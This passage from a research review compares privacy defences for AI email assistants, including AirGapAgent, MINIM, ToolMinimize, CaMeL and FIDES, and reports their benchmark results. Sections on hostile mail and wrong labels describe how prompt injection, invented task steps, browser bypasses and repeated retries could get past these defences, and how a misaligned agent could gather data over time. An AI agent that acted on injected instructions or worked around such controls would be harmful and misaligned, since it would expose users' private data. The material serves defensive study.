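A metadata permission gives Joan's assistant the same fields whatever she asks for. Several research systems instead select data by task, so a question about the clinic retrieves the clinic's message but not her bank balance. This usually reveals much less, and it helps most with an over-eager agent. It is less reliable against hostile mail, because the component that selects the data may have to read messages from strangers. Most published tests included no attacker.

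### When a flow of information is proper

Most of these systems draw on contextual integrity, a theory that defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information rather than as secrecy (Nissenbaum, 2019, *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*). Whether a flow is appropriate depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what type of information it is, and the condition on which it is shared, such as confidentiality or consent.

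The clinic can properly remind Joan of her appointment in confidence. If her assistant sends the same line to her manager, the information is unchanged, but the sender, the recipient and the condition under which it is shared are different, so sharing it breaks the norms of healthcare. Those norms protect more than Joan's own interests, because patients may avoid seeing a doctor if they fear that their information will reach the wrong people. A metadata permission depends on little besides the type of information, and even that is determined by whether the information is in a header or a body.

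The theory has two gaps that matter for assistants. First, its five parameters describe where information goes but not what the recipient does with it. Nissenbaum says she is increasingly persuaded that "use" should be a sixth. In the payslip example, the assistant had permission to read the code, and the trouble began when it used it. Second, Nissenbaum asks whether norms for individual pieces of data are enough to govern what somebody infers from them together. This is the problem in the example of Joan's solicitor, recruiter and Human Resources.

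Software developers have mostly reduced the theory to the simpler rule of sharing only what the task needs. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, object that a task is much narrower than a social context such as healthcare, and that the theory doesn't equate privacy with data minimisation. They don't consider the resulting systems worthless. But their objection matters in practice, because a task can need something the assistant shouldn't use, such as Joan's sign-in code.

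### Finding the clinic appointment

Suppose Joan asks her assistant to find her clinic appointment. The table compares two field rules with a task rule that works perfectly.

| Rule | What the assistant receives | Can it answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Headers with subjects | All eight lines, including the code, the balance and the name of the redundancy file | Yes |
| Headers without subjects | Eight senders and times | No, because the appointment time is in the subject |
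| Only what the task needs | Line 2 | Yes |

The task rule reveals the least and still gives Joan her answer. It could also have passed on the time if the clinic had put it in the body of the message. In that case, a metadata permission would have exposed all eight headers without giving Joan the time.

The task rule looks worse with other requests. If Joan asks what she missed this morning, the rule may let all eight lines through. If she asks for her payslip, it may let the sign-in code through, because the assistant needs the code to get the payslip. A filter like the one Meta reportedly uses for Muse would withhold the code in both cases.

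Something also has to identify line 2 as the right one. Ordinary software can match the clinic's address, but interpreting a request in everyday language usually requires a model, and that model may have to read the other seven lines to rule them out.

### Selecting data before talking to an outsider

Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *AirGapAgent*, separated the choice of data from the conversation in which an outsider might try to influence it. Their design uses two language models:

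1. The user states a task, such as booking a table at a restaurant.
2. The first model, called the minimiser, reads the task, the user's data and a general privacy instruction. It selects the data that the task calls for.
3. The second model talks to the restaurant and has only the selected data.
4. If the restaurant asks for anything else, the second model can refer the request to the user, who decides whether to share it.

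Nothing the restaurant writes reaches the minimiser. An outsider may still deceive the second model, but that model can't reveal a fact it never received.

The researchers tested this with 20 invented people, 26 facts about each and eight tasks. In the attack, an outsider asked for a private fact and made up circumstances in which sharing it would seem proper, as phishing emails do. The table shows how often the private facts stayed protected in an easier, multiple-choice part of the test.

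| Model | Single model, no attack | Single model, attack | AirGapAgent, attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 94.4% | 45.2% | 96.7% |
| Gemini Pro | 95.7% | 37.6% | 92.0% |
| GPT-4 | 93.8% | 31.4% | 86.8% |
| Mistral Large | 88.9% | 34.8% | 90.9% |

The protection also reduced how often AirGapAgent shared what it should. Without an attack, it correctly shared 88.7% of the facts that the tasks called for, compared with 98.9% for a single Gemini Ultra model. These models date from 2023 and early 2024, and current ones may be harder to fool, but the benefit of withholding a fact doesn't depend on how well the second model resists persuasion.

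With open questions and the full set of facts and tasks, AirGapAgent's score under attack was lower, at 84.2%. This probably understates the protection, because the scoring counts any answer except a refusal as a failure, even if the model is only guessing. For example, the minimiser withheld the fact about pets every time, yet the score for pets was 30%. But some guesses may be right, since an email address can reveal a person's name.

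A vague request lowered the average score more than the attack did. When the researchers told the system only the general area, such as healthcare, instead of the actual task, it fell from 96.8% to 68.6%, even though the outsider used no tricks. Joan would therefore be much better protected if she asked for her clinic appointment than if she asked for help with her health.

Gemini Ultra also labeled which facts were appropriate to share in each task, and the researchers then checked its labels. It labeled holiday preferences as suitable for a job interview, on the grounds that an employer might need to plan shifts. Its high scores may partly reflect agreement with its own labels.

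### Whether models know what a task needs

AirGapAgent depends on the minimiser's judgement, which other studies give reasons to doubt. *AgentDAM* (Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues, 2025) gave web agents 246 tasks on working copies of a shopping site, a forum and GitLab (a site for developing software). Each task came with a document or chat that mixed useful information with private details the agent didn't need. In one, the agent had to comment on a proposed code change, using a chat that also mentioned a colleague's planned absence. Nobody attacked the agents, so any leaks would come from their own over-eagerness.

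The researchers counted a failure if the agent typed any private detail the task didn't need. They then added privacy instructions with worked examples. Each cell in the table shows the result before and after that change.

| Model | No private detail disclosed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.8% → 91.5% | 45.5% → 41.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74.8% → 89.4% | 48.0% → 42.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 88.2% → 93.9% | 40.2% → 38.6% |
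| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.2% → 93.5% | 35.0% → 30.9% |

The instructions helped mostly with forum posts, into which agents sometimes pasted a whole conversation. Before the change, at least one model disclosed something in 162 of the 246 tasks, and afterwards in 73. Forum posts account for 71 of the 89 tasks that improved, while GitLab comments did not improve. This may be partly because the example the researchers print from their instructions is a forum post.

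In another test, GPT-4o removed unneeded details before the agent began. This raised GPT-4o's privacy score to 85.8%, a smaller gain than the instructions produced. A separate selector therefore isn't automatically better at judging what a task needs. Its advantage is that an outsider can't talk the agent into revealing details the selector withheld. A test without attackers can't measure that advantage.

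Zharmagambetov and colleagues conclude that asking a model whether it would be proper to share something makes its behaviour look better than it is. However, their comparison appears to use task completion scores by mistake instead of privacy scores. On the privacy scores, GPT-4o does score much higher when asked (91.5%) than when acting (63.8%), but both Llama models behaved better than their answers suggested, so asking a model can either overstate or understate how well it protects privacy.

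Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, measured how little personal detail a model needs to give a good enough answer. Their software can remove each personal detail it detects in a user's message, make it vaguer or keep it, so a message with eight details has up to 3⁸ = 6,561 versions. The software starts with a version that hides as many details as possible. If the model's answer isn't good enough, it tries progressively more revealing versions until one passes.

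The researchers ran this search on 533 messages, including ordinary chats and medical and legal exam questions. In the chats, GPT-5 still gave an acceptable answer with 85.7% of the details removed and another 8.6% made vaguer. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, only 19.3% could be removed. Stronger models generally needed fewer details, but Exaone, with 32 billion parameters, tolerated less removal than a Qwen model with 7 billion.

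These figures are high partly because the software puts the original details back into the reply before another model judges it, so a letter addressed to a placeholder can still end up with the right name on it. An assistant could restore the details for Joan in the same way on her own device.

The search can't protect Joan, because for ordinary requests it compares each answer with the one the model gives after seeing the full message. A working system has to predict what the model needs. When Zhou and colleagues asked models to do this, they usually shared more than the search had shown to be necessary, and often made a detail vaguer when they could have removed it. A stronger model can work with less of Joan's mail, but it may not be able to choose which parts to leave out.

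### A filter on the user's device

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MINIM*, trained a small model to make that choice. Minim runs on the user's device, between the screen and an agent on a remote server. It takes the user's task and a structured description of the screen, which lists each button, link and piece of text, and sends the agent a reduced version of that description.

Minim gives every element two scores from 0 to 10, one for how sensitive it is and one for how necessary it is to the task. It removes elements that score below 1 for necessity. It then masks any remaining element that scores 5 or more for sensitivity by replacing its content with a placeholder, and leaves the rest unchanged.

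The researchers took 150 pages from a shop, Reddit and Gmail and inserted sign-in codes, password prompts and private notifications into them. They combined the pages with 27 kinds of task to get 5,403 cases, and kept 662 for testing. The last column of the table shows how much sensitive, unneeded content each method exposed, compared with sending the whole page.

| Method | Needed elements kept | Needed buttons and input boxes kept | Unneeded sensitive content exposed |
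|---|---|---|---|
| Minim | 94.9% | 99.3% | 10.1% |
| Selection by necessity alone | 94.5% | 97.3% | 20.3% |
| Selection by sensitivity alone | 4.0% | 3.9% | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B assigns the scores | 96.6% | 99.6% | 31.2% |

Selection by sensitivity alone is the closest of these to a field rule, because it ignores the task. The comparison is rather harsh on it, since the researchers set it to keep the least sensitive fifth of each page, and much of a page is layout. More surprisingly, Llama, a general model many times the size of Minim, kept slightly more of what the task needed than Minim did but exposed three times as much.

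Minim withheld or masked more than 99.9% of the inserted codes, passwords and notifications, so it would very likely have caught line 1 of Joan's inbox. However, the codes in the training and test pages came from the same process, so an unfamiliar company's template might be harder to recognise. Minim exposed 1.9% of the unneeded sensitive content on Gmail pages and 13.5% on Reddit pages.

The scores count surviving elements, including masked ones, rather than tasks that an agent finishes. This matters for the clinic appointment because the scoring guide rates private messages as highly sensitive, so Minim might classify line 2 as necessary for Joan's task and still mask it. The assistant would then know that a message existed but not when the appointment was. For the payslip, the same rule would help Joan, because Minim would mask the code even if it classified it as necessary.

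Yu and colleagues assume that the remote service carries out the task honestly but may collect whatever it sees. They exclude prompt injection, and they don't measure how much an agent learns over many steps.

### Rewriting what the agent sends

An agent can also reveal too much when it uses a tool. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) gave three models 20 everyday requests and found unneeded private data in 81% to 88% of the resulting tool calls. Explicit privacy instructions reduced this to between 36% and 76%, depending on the model. When asked to schedule couples counselling, all three models put the therapist's name in the calendar event's title, where "Appointment" would have been enough.

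ToolMinimize sits between the agent and its tools. It takes each call, along with the tool's description of its fields, and passes on a version with less data. It first looks for private data, then works out which fields the tool needs. It can delete, replace, shorten or generalize a value. If Joan's assistant added her appointment to a calendar run by another company, ToolMinimize would give the event a generic title so the company wouldn't learn about the oncology clinic.

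Li and Xu measure the exposure in each call by adding up a cost for every private item:

cost = Σ (S × E × N).

S is the item's sensitivity, from 1 to 4. E is higher when the user has less reason to trust the tool's operator, from 0.2 for software on the user's device to 1 for an outside company with no data agreement. N is 0 if the tool needs the item and 1 if it doesn't. In one example, an agent asks an outside weather service for the weather at a cancer hospital and gives the hospital's name, street and postcode. The total is 4 + 3 + 3 = 10. ToolMinimize replaces these details with the name of the city, which lowers the total to 0.

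ToolMinimize reduced the measured exposure of private data by 81.2% to 92.0%, depending on the model, across 307 calls by the then-current versions of three models. The reduction was 79.0% in a test with 25 real tools whose descriptions didn't specify how much detail they needed. These figures cover only the private data that ToolMinimize detected. The standard version detected 43.5% of direct identifiers, such as email addresses and phone numbers, and adding language software raised this to 73.9%.

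The cost measure is also a poor guide to harm. When three models rated how harmful each call was, their ratings had almost no correlation with its cost. Li and Xu reply that they designed the measure to rank methods, and that the ranking stayed the same when they varied the weights. That is a fair defence of the ranking, but it doesn't show that a method with a 90% lower cost causes 90% less harm.

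Of 20 trials that ran to the end, 16 gave results equivalent to those of the original calls. In the other four, which all involved maps, ToolMinimize had removed an address that the tool needed. Directions to Joan's clinic would raise the same problem, because the destination is the sensitive detail.

The gap is larger for email. A tool that sends email needs the body, so N is 0 for everything in it and the standard version lets the whole body through. An optional check asks GPT-4o whether each private detail is essential to the task, and it removed all the measured excess from the email calls in the test. An assistant that can send email practically needs this check, although it adds about 0.8 seconds per call and shows the private details to another model.

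### Hostile mail and altered tasks

AirGapAgent's protection depends on both the task and the user's data being trustworthy. In the tests, the data were a list of facts about the user. Joan's mailbox contains other people's writing, so a minimiser that searched it would read every sender's subject line, and a hostile sender might word one so that the minimiser treated the solicitors' reply as part of the clinic task. The separation would still protect Joan from the outsider in the conversation, but not from one who had written to her earlier. A developer could reduce this risk by having ordinary software pick out the clinic's messages first.

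Minim reads outsiders' text too. It outputs only scores, which can't carry an instruction, but an attacker might be able to word a message so that it scores highly for necessity. If Minim kept the message, the agent would receive the attacker's instruction in full. ToolMinimize reads whatever the agent puts into a call, which can include text from a hostile email.

An attacker may also try to change the task. AirGapAgent and Minim both take the task from the user, but an agent doing a long job often divides it into smaller steps. If the developer let the agent describe each step to the selector, a hijacked or misaligned agent could invent a step that required the solicitors' email. The description therefore has to come from Joan or from software the agent can't influence.

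None of the evaluations used an attacker who kept adjusting the attack to get past the defence. Bagdasarian and colleagues assume an outsider who knows how AirGapAgent works, but their tests used deceptive questions written by a model, with only one per conversation. The AgentDAM and Minim evaluations had no attackers. Li and Xu tried ten fixed ways of disguising private data, one of which escaped detection completely. Zhou and colleagues asked two models to guess the hidden details. Across all message sources, the models recovered at most 7.7% of the details that had been removed and 14.9% of those made vaguer.

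This omission matters more for Minim and ToolMinimize, which have to recognise sensitive data correctly each time, than for AirGapAgent's conversation with an outsider, where no question can extract a fact that the second model doesn't have.

| System | Hijacked agent | Misaligned agent | Over-eager agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AirGapAgent | Can reveal only what the minimiser selected | Has the same limit for each task | Can't use withheld data, but may get a code the task needs |
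| AgentDAM's privacy instructions | May ignore them | May ignore them | Discloses less |
| Zhou and colleagues' search | A yardstick, not a working defence | The same | Shows how much the agent could do without |
| Minim | Sees less, but nobody has tested it against hostile text | Sees less at each step, but can build up a picture | Gets a placeholder instead of a code, if Minim recognises it |
| ToolMinimize | Has already read the data and may disguise it | The same | Sends less, which is what the system is for |

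A misaligned agent can also accumulate data over many tasks. If it saw a random 5% of Joan's mailbox in each task and remembered everything, it would have seen about 92% after 50 tasks. Real requests revisit the same messages, so the total would grow more slowly, and a developer could slow it further by starting each task with an agent that has no memory of earlier tasks.

Cheong and colleagues, who propose checking a form before the agent submits it, object that AirGapAgent and AgentDAM limit an agent's authorised scope but not its reachable scope. This is true of AgentDAM's instructions, which leave all the data in front of the agent. The objection applies less well to AirGapAgent, whose second model cannot open the rest of the user's data. But a browser signed in to Joan's mailbox would let that model bypass the minimiser, just as it lets an assistant bypass a metadata permission.

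## Limits that hold whatever the agent does

AirGapAgent withholds data from the model that talks to outsiders. Computer scientists have worked out what such restrictions guarantee and how much a partial view can reveal. A strict limit on what an agent receives protects a sign-in code very well but does little to protect a yes-or-no fact, such as whether Joan is ill. Newer systems also label data and check each of the agent's actions against the labels. In tests, these systems have stopped nearly every attack, but their agents finish fewer tasks.

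### When changing the secret changes nothing

The strictest guarantee is noninterference. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined it for groups of people who share a computer system. One group doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. This means that deleting the first group's commands from any sequence of commands must leave the second group's output unchanged.

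Noninterference means that changing a secret changes nothing the observer sees. Suppose Joan's assistant gets only the sender and time of each message. If Northway Payroll had sent her the code 902116 instead of 418207, the assistant would have received the same data, so no model, however capable, could work out the code from it. If the assistant also gets the subject line and the code appears there, changing the code changes what the assistant sees, and the guarantee fails.

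A view can satisfy noninterference for one secret and not for another. Goguen and Meseguer give the example of a file that doesn't exist at first. If the commands for creating and changing it don't interfere with a user, the system will always report to that user that the file doesn't exist, whatever anyone else does. Google Drive's metadata scopes fail that standard for Joan's redundancy file, because its name appears in the list as soon as she has access to it.

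Goguen and Meseguer also state that their approach doesn't cover inferring unauthorised information from authorised information, which they call the aggregation problem. An assistant that is allowed to see who writes to Joan can therefore follow its policy and still infer that her job may be at risk.

Noninterference is also too strict for most of what an assistant does. To tell Joan about a message, the assistant has to receive something that depends on the message. For such cases it helps to measure how much a view reveals.

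### Measuring a leak in bits

Min-entropy leakage compares an observer's chance of guessing a secret in one try before and after seeing the data:

leakage = log₂ (chance after the view / chance before the view).

Before seeing anything, an observer's chance of guessing the secret is the probability of its most likely value. The chance afterwards is an average over everything the observer might see, assuming they make the best guess each time. Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018), in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, credit this definition to the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith.

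A random six-digit code has a million equally likely values. The table shows what two views of Northway Payroll's email leak about it.

| View | Chance before | Chance after | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject line with the code | 1 in 1,000,000 | Certain | log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 19.9 bits |
| Sender and time only | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | log₂ 1 = 0 bits |

The sender and time reveal nothing about the code, but they still suggest that Joan has a Northway account and is signing in. If an observer had thought 20 payroll companies equally likely, revealing which one she uses would leak log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits. A leakage figure therefore means little unless we specify which secret it refers to.

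Min-entropy leakage suits codes better than older measures that average the information gained. Suppose Northway Payroll put the code in the subject line of only one email in eight. The average measure would give about 2.5 bits, which sounds harmless. Min-entropy leakage would be 16.9 bits, because an observer could get the code one time in eight instead of one in a million. *Quantitative Information Flow and Side Channels* (Bultan, 2021) gives a similar example, in which a program that sometimes reveals a whole secret looks safer on average than one that always reveals a small part of it.

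However, the measure is a poor guide to harm when a fact is rare. If one person in 100 like Joan has cancer, an observer who guesses "no" is already right 99% of the time. Learning the truth raises that to 100%, which counts as a leak of only about 0.015 bits, though the disclosure would be far worse for Joan than the loss of an expired code. Issa and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the largest leak about anything an observer might want to guess from the data. On that stricter measure, a view that reveals a yes-or-no fact can leak a whole bit.

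### A ceiling on repeated answers

Suppose an agent can learn about a mailbox only through answers of b bits, so that each answer has at most 2ᵇ possible values. After k answers, the agent has seen one of at most 2ᵏᵇ sequences. It can make one best guess for each sequence, so its guesses cover at most 2ᵏᵇ values of the secret. The chance that the real value is among them is at most 2ᵏᵇ times the chance of the single most likely value. Taking logarithms gives the limit:

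leakage after k answers ≤ kb bits.

The limit holds even if the agent chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. A lemma in *Fuzzy Extractors*, a paper on making secure keys from fingerprints and other noisy data, gives the same kind of limit for an observer who already has other information. Issa and colleagues show that processing the answers further can't increase the leakage. A more capable model may get closer to the limit but can't exceed it.

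The table applies the limit to a six-digit code. It compares yes-or-no answers with the 48 possible records an assistant might receive from a reader restricted to fixed categories.

| Answers | Highest possible chance with yes or no | Highest possible chance with 48 records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 21,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 434 |
| 3 | 1 in 125,000 | 1 in 9 |
| 4 | 1 in 62,500 | No protection |
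| 10 | 1 in 977 | No protection |
| 20 | No protection | No protection |

These are upper limits, and most answers about a mailbox would reveal nothing about the code. Fixed categories help by reducing b, and a cap on the number of questions reduces k. Gmail does not run searches for applications that have only the metadata scope, which removes one source of such answers.

The limit works best for secrets that are hard to guess and soon expire. A developer has to limit answers about a code only until the code expires, and can then reset the count. Joan's illness may matter for years, so the count would have to cover every answer the assistant ever receives. Even then, the limit would offer little protection, because one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question.

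The developer also has to count every possible outcome. If a system can answer yes, answer no or fail to answer, each question can reveal up to log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.6. The limit doesn't cover what the agent learns through other tools, such as a browser.

### Why noise suits statistics

Differential privacy adds randomness to limit how much any one person's data can affect an answer. If two datasets differ only in one person's data, the probability of getting any given answer from one must be at most e^ε times the probability of getting it from the other. A smaller ε gives stronger protection.

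Suppose a company wants to know how many of its 10,000 staff have had mail from an employment solicitor, and the true number is 300. With ε = 0.5, the company can meet the definition by adding random noise that changes the count by two on average. An answer of 298 is as useful as 300, and it changes an observer's odds that Joan has had such mail by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65.

The same protection would make Joan's assistant nearly useless to her. Suppose she asks whether she has a clinic appointment on Thursday, and the system has to protect each message the way a company's statistics protect each employee. It must then give each answer with similar probability whether or not her mailbox contains the clinic's reminder. If the system is right with probability p in both cases, p/(1 − p) can be at most e^0.5, so p can't exceed 62%, which is only slightly better than a coin toss.

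Adding noise works for the company because it doesn't need to know about any particular employee, but it doesn't work for Joan, who wants to know about one particular message. Differential privacy is also the formal limit that made Xin and colleagues' generated medical records so unhelpful.

Differential privacy limits what can leak about each person, which a limit on total leakage doesn't do. Alvim (2011), in *Differential Privacy*, shows that differential privacy implies a limit on min-entropy leakage, but that the reverse isn't true. A company that published one employee's whole mailbox might leak only a tiny part of its data but everything about that employee. Differential privacy rules this out, so it would suit an employer or provider that studies how thousands of people use their assistants.

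### Labels on data and rules for actions

An assistant that has to read Joan's mail in full needs another kind of limit. Information-flow control attaches labels to data, carries them along as the data moves, and checks them before the agent acts. CaMeL, by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), applies this to agents, as does Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*.

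FIDES uses two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived even partly from untrusted data is untrusted. A confidentiality label lists who may read the data. If Joan and Ruth Pell may read the solicitors' email, and Joan and Human Resources may read the meeting invitation, only Joan may read a summary of both.

Before each action, ordinary software checks the labels against a set of rules. One rule allows an action with consequences, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data influenced it. Another allows the agent to send data only to people who are allowed to read it. The model can't override these checks, because they don't rely on its judgment.

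With labels alone, an agent could do very little after reading an email. Anyone can write to Joan, so her mail is untrusted, and so is every decision an agent makes with that mail in its context. CaMeL and FIDES therefore divide the work between a planner, which chooses the actions, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text but has no tools. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, explains that CaMeL's planner writes a short program based on the user's request. Suppose Joan asks her assistant to send her sister the time of her clinic appointment:

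1. The planner sees only Joan's request. It writes a program that finds the clinic's message, extracts the time and sends it to her sister.
2. The software that runs the program fetches the message. It records where the message came from and who may read it.
3. The quarantined model extracts the time. A hostile message might make it return the wrong time, but can't add a step to the program or change the recipient.
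4. Before the email goes out, the software checks the labels. A strict rule would block it, because Joan's sister isn't among the readers of the clinic's message. A looser rule would allow it, because the decision to send it came from Joan's request.

FIDES gives its planner more freedom. The planner normally sees a placeholder instead of untrusted text. It can open the placeholder, but doing so tightens the limits on what it may do next. It can also query the quarantined model for a yes-or-no answer or a choice from a fixed list. The label records the type of answer, so a rule can allow one bit of untrusted influence while rejecting a free-form sentence.

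### What the protection costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and messaging software. Some of the data the agents read contains attackers' instructions. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent and 21 against FIDES with its rules switched off. With the rules on, none succeeded. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes, but the researchers checked them by hand and judged that they weren't real.

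The next table shows how many tasks the agents completed when nobody attacked them.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Labels and rules, but no placeholders | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with its rules on | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, FIDES completed about 50% of tasks and the unprotected agent 84%. Many of the failures were intentional. For instance, some banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the rules forbid. Joan's job would raise the same problem, since paying a supplier means acting on an invoice that somebody else wrote.

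Other failures came from the model, which sometimes confused the placeholders or opened them unnecessarily. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Both models are old, so a current one would probably fail fewer tasks for these reasons, but the rules would still block the same actions.

Sources disagree about how much CaMeL reduces an agent's ability to complete tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its task performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent or better-known defences, but gives no figures. In a test in *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw, a competing defence, completed 59. SecureClaw's developers had to adapt CaMeL to their test, which may have lowered its score. The disagreement may also be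 partly due to whether testers switched on CaMeL's rules. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching them on halves the number of banking tasks CaMeL completes.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that these comparisons overstate the drawbacks of protection. Many real agents ask for approval before every consequential action, whereas the unprotected agents in the tests act without asking. The researchers therefore counted the AgentDojo tasks each agent could finish without asking anyone. They also tested Prudentia, a successor to FIDES that shows the planner the labels and rules so it can plan around them. These are the results with the model o3-mini.

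| Agent | Tasks completed without approval |
|---|---|
| Asks before every action with consequences | 24.3% |
| Labels and rules, but no placeholders | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | 59.1% |

Labels let an agent do more by itself if the user would otherwise have to approve its actions, because the agent has to ask only when an action breaks a rule. But an agent that already acts without approval would still complete fewer tasks under FIDES or Prudentia.

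AgentDojo's tasks may also be too easy. CaMeL has to write its program before it sees the data, which is harder when the next step depends on what is on the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), programs for operating a computer averaged about 41 tool calls and about 40 choices between different steps, compared with five and four on AgentDojo. An assistant that books Joan's travel through a browser would face the same difficulty. *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark with more tasks of this kind, found that several defences completed far fewer tasks than on AgentDojo.

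### What a proof covers

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents that tracks labels through every step. They proved a form of noninterference for every program in the language, including those a model writes at run time, and a computer checked the proof. In AgentDojo's banking tests, their agent resisted the attack in all but two of 1,296 runs. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL does with its rules switched off.

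The two failures don't necessarily contradict the proof. It shows that the software tracks labels correctly, but a developer still has to choose the labels and rules.

FIDES provides a weaker guarantee, which Costa and colleagues call explicit secrecy. It covers data that the agent copies or transforms, but not what an observer could learn from the agent's choice of actions. If Joan's assistant contacted her sister only when the clinic had written, her sister could infer from even an empty message that the clinic had written. Costa and colleagues consider full noninterference too restrictive, because it would stop the agent from taking almost any visible action after reading something private.

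CaMeL has no comparable proof, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in its tracking. One gap lets each run reveal one bit, depending on whether a rule blocked the run, and the software can then try again. One bit is usually tolerable, but the bits add up over retries, and 20 runs could in principle reveal a whole sign-in code. Garby and colleagues' own guarantee also allows a leak through whether a program finishes, but without unrestricted retries.

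### Wrong labels, timing and approval

These guarantees depend on correct labels. In their tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. This gave them a clear baseline, but a developer protecting Joan's mailbox wouldn't know in advance which fields an attacker would use. If the developer thought the subject line was harmless metadata, they might mark it as trusted, and a hostile sender could then use it to put an instruction straight into the planner's context.

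Confidentiality labels can also be wrong. FIDES treats an email's sender and recipients as its readers. In the payslip example, Northway Payroll sent the code, so it counts as a reader, and a rule based on readers would presumably let Joan's assistant enter the code on Northway's own website. The rule protects the code from outsiders but doesn't stop an over-eager agent from using it. To prevent that, a developer would need a separate rule against entering codes without Joan's approval.

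FIDES's guarantee doesn't cover timing, the size of network packets, or the order in which the agent uses its tools. Labels therefore don't prevent the kind of traffic analysis that AgentPrint uses.

CaMeL, FIDES and Prudentia also assume that the planner is trustworthy. A misaligned planner could write its own harmful program, and a rule that checks only for untrusted data would let it run. A strict rule about who may read Joan's secrets would still stop that program from emailing them to a stranger, but it might not stop the planner from misusing them in an email to someone already allowed to read them.

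Finally, Joan can approve the release of data or tell the system to trust it. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email that lists ten things to do. Prudentia can ask the user to endorse the email once, instead of asking about each action. But after Joan endorses it, the system trusts all of its text, including any she can't see. If the email contained an invisible instruction like the one in the invoice fraud of October 2026, the rules would no longer block that instruction. Kolluri and colleagues recommend showing users where data came from and how the system has labelled it, but leave the design of such a screen to future work.
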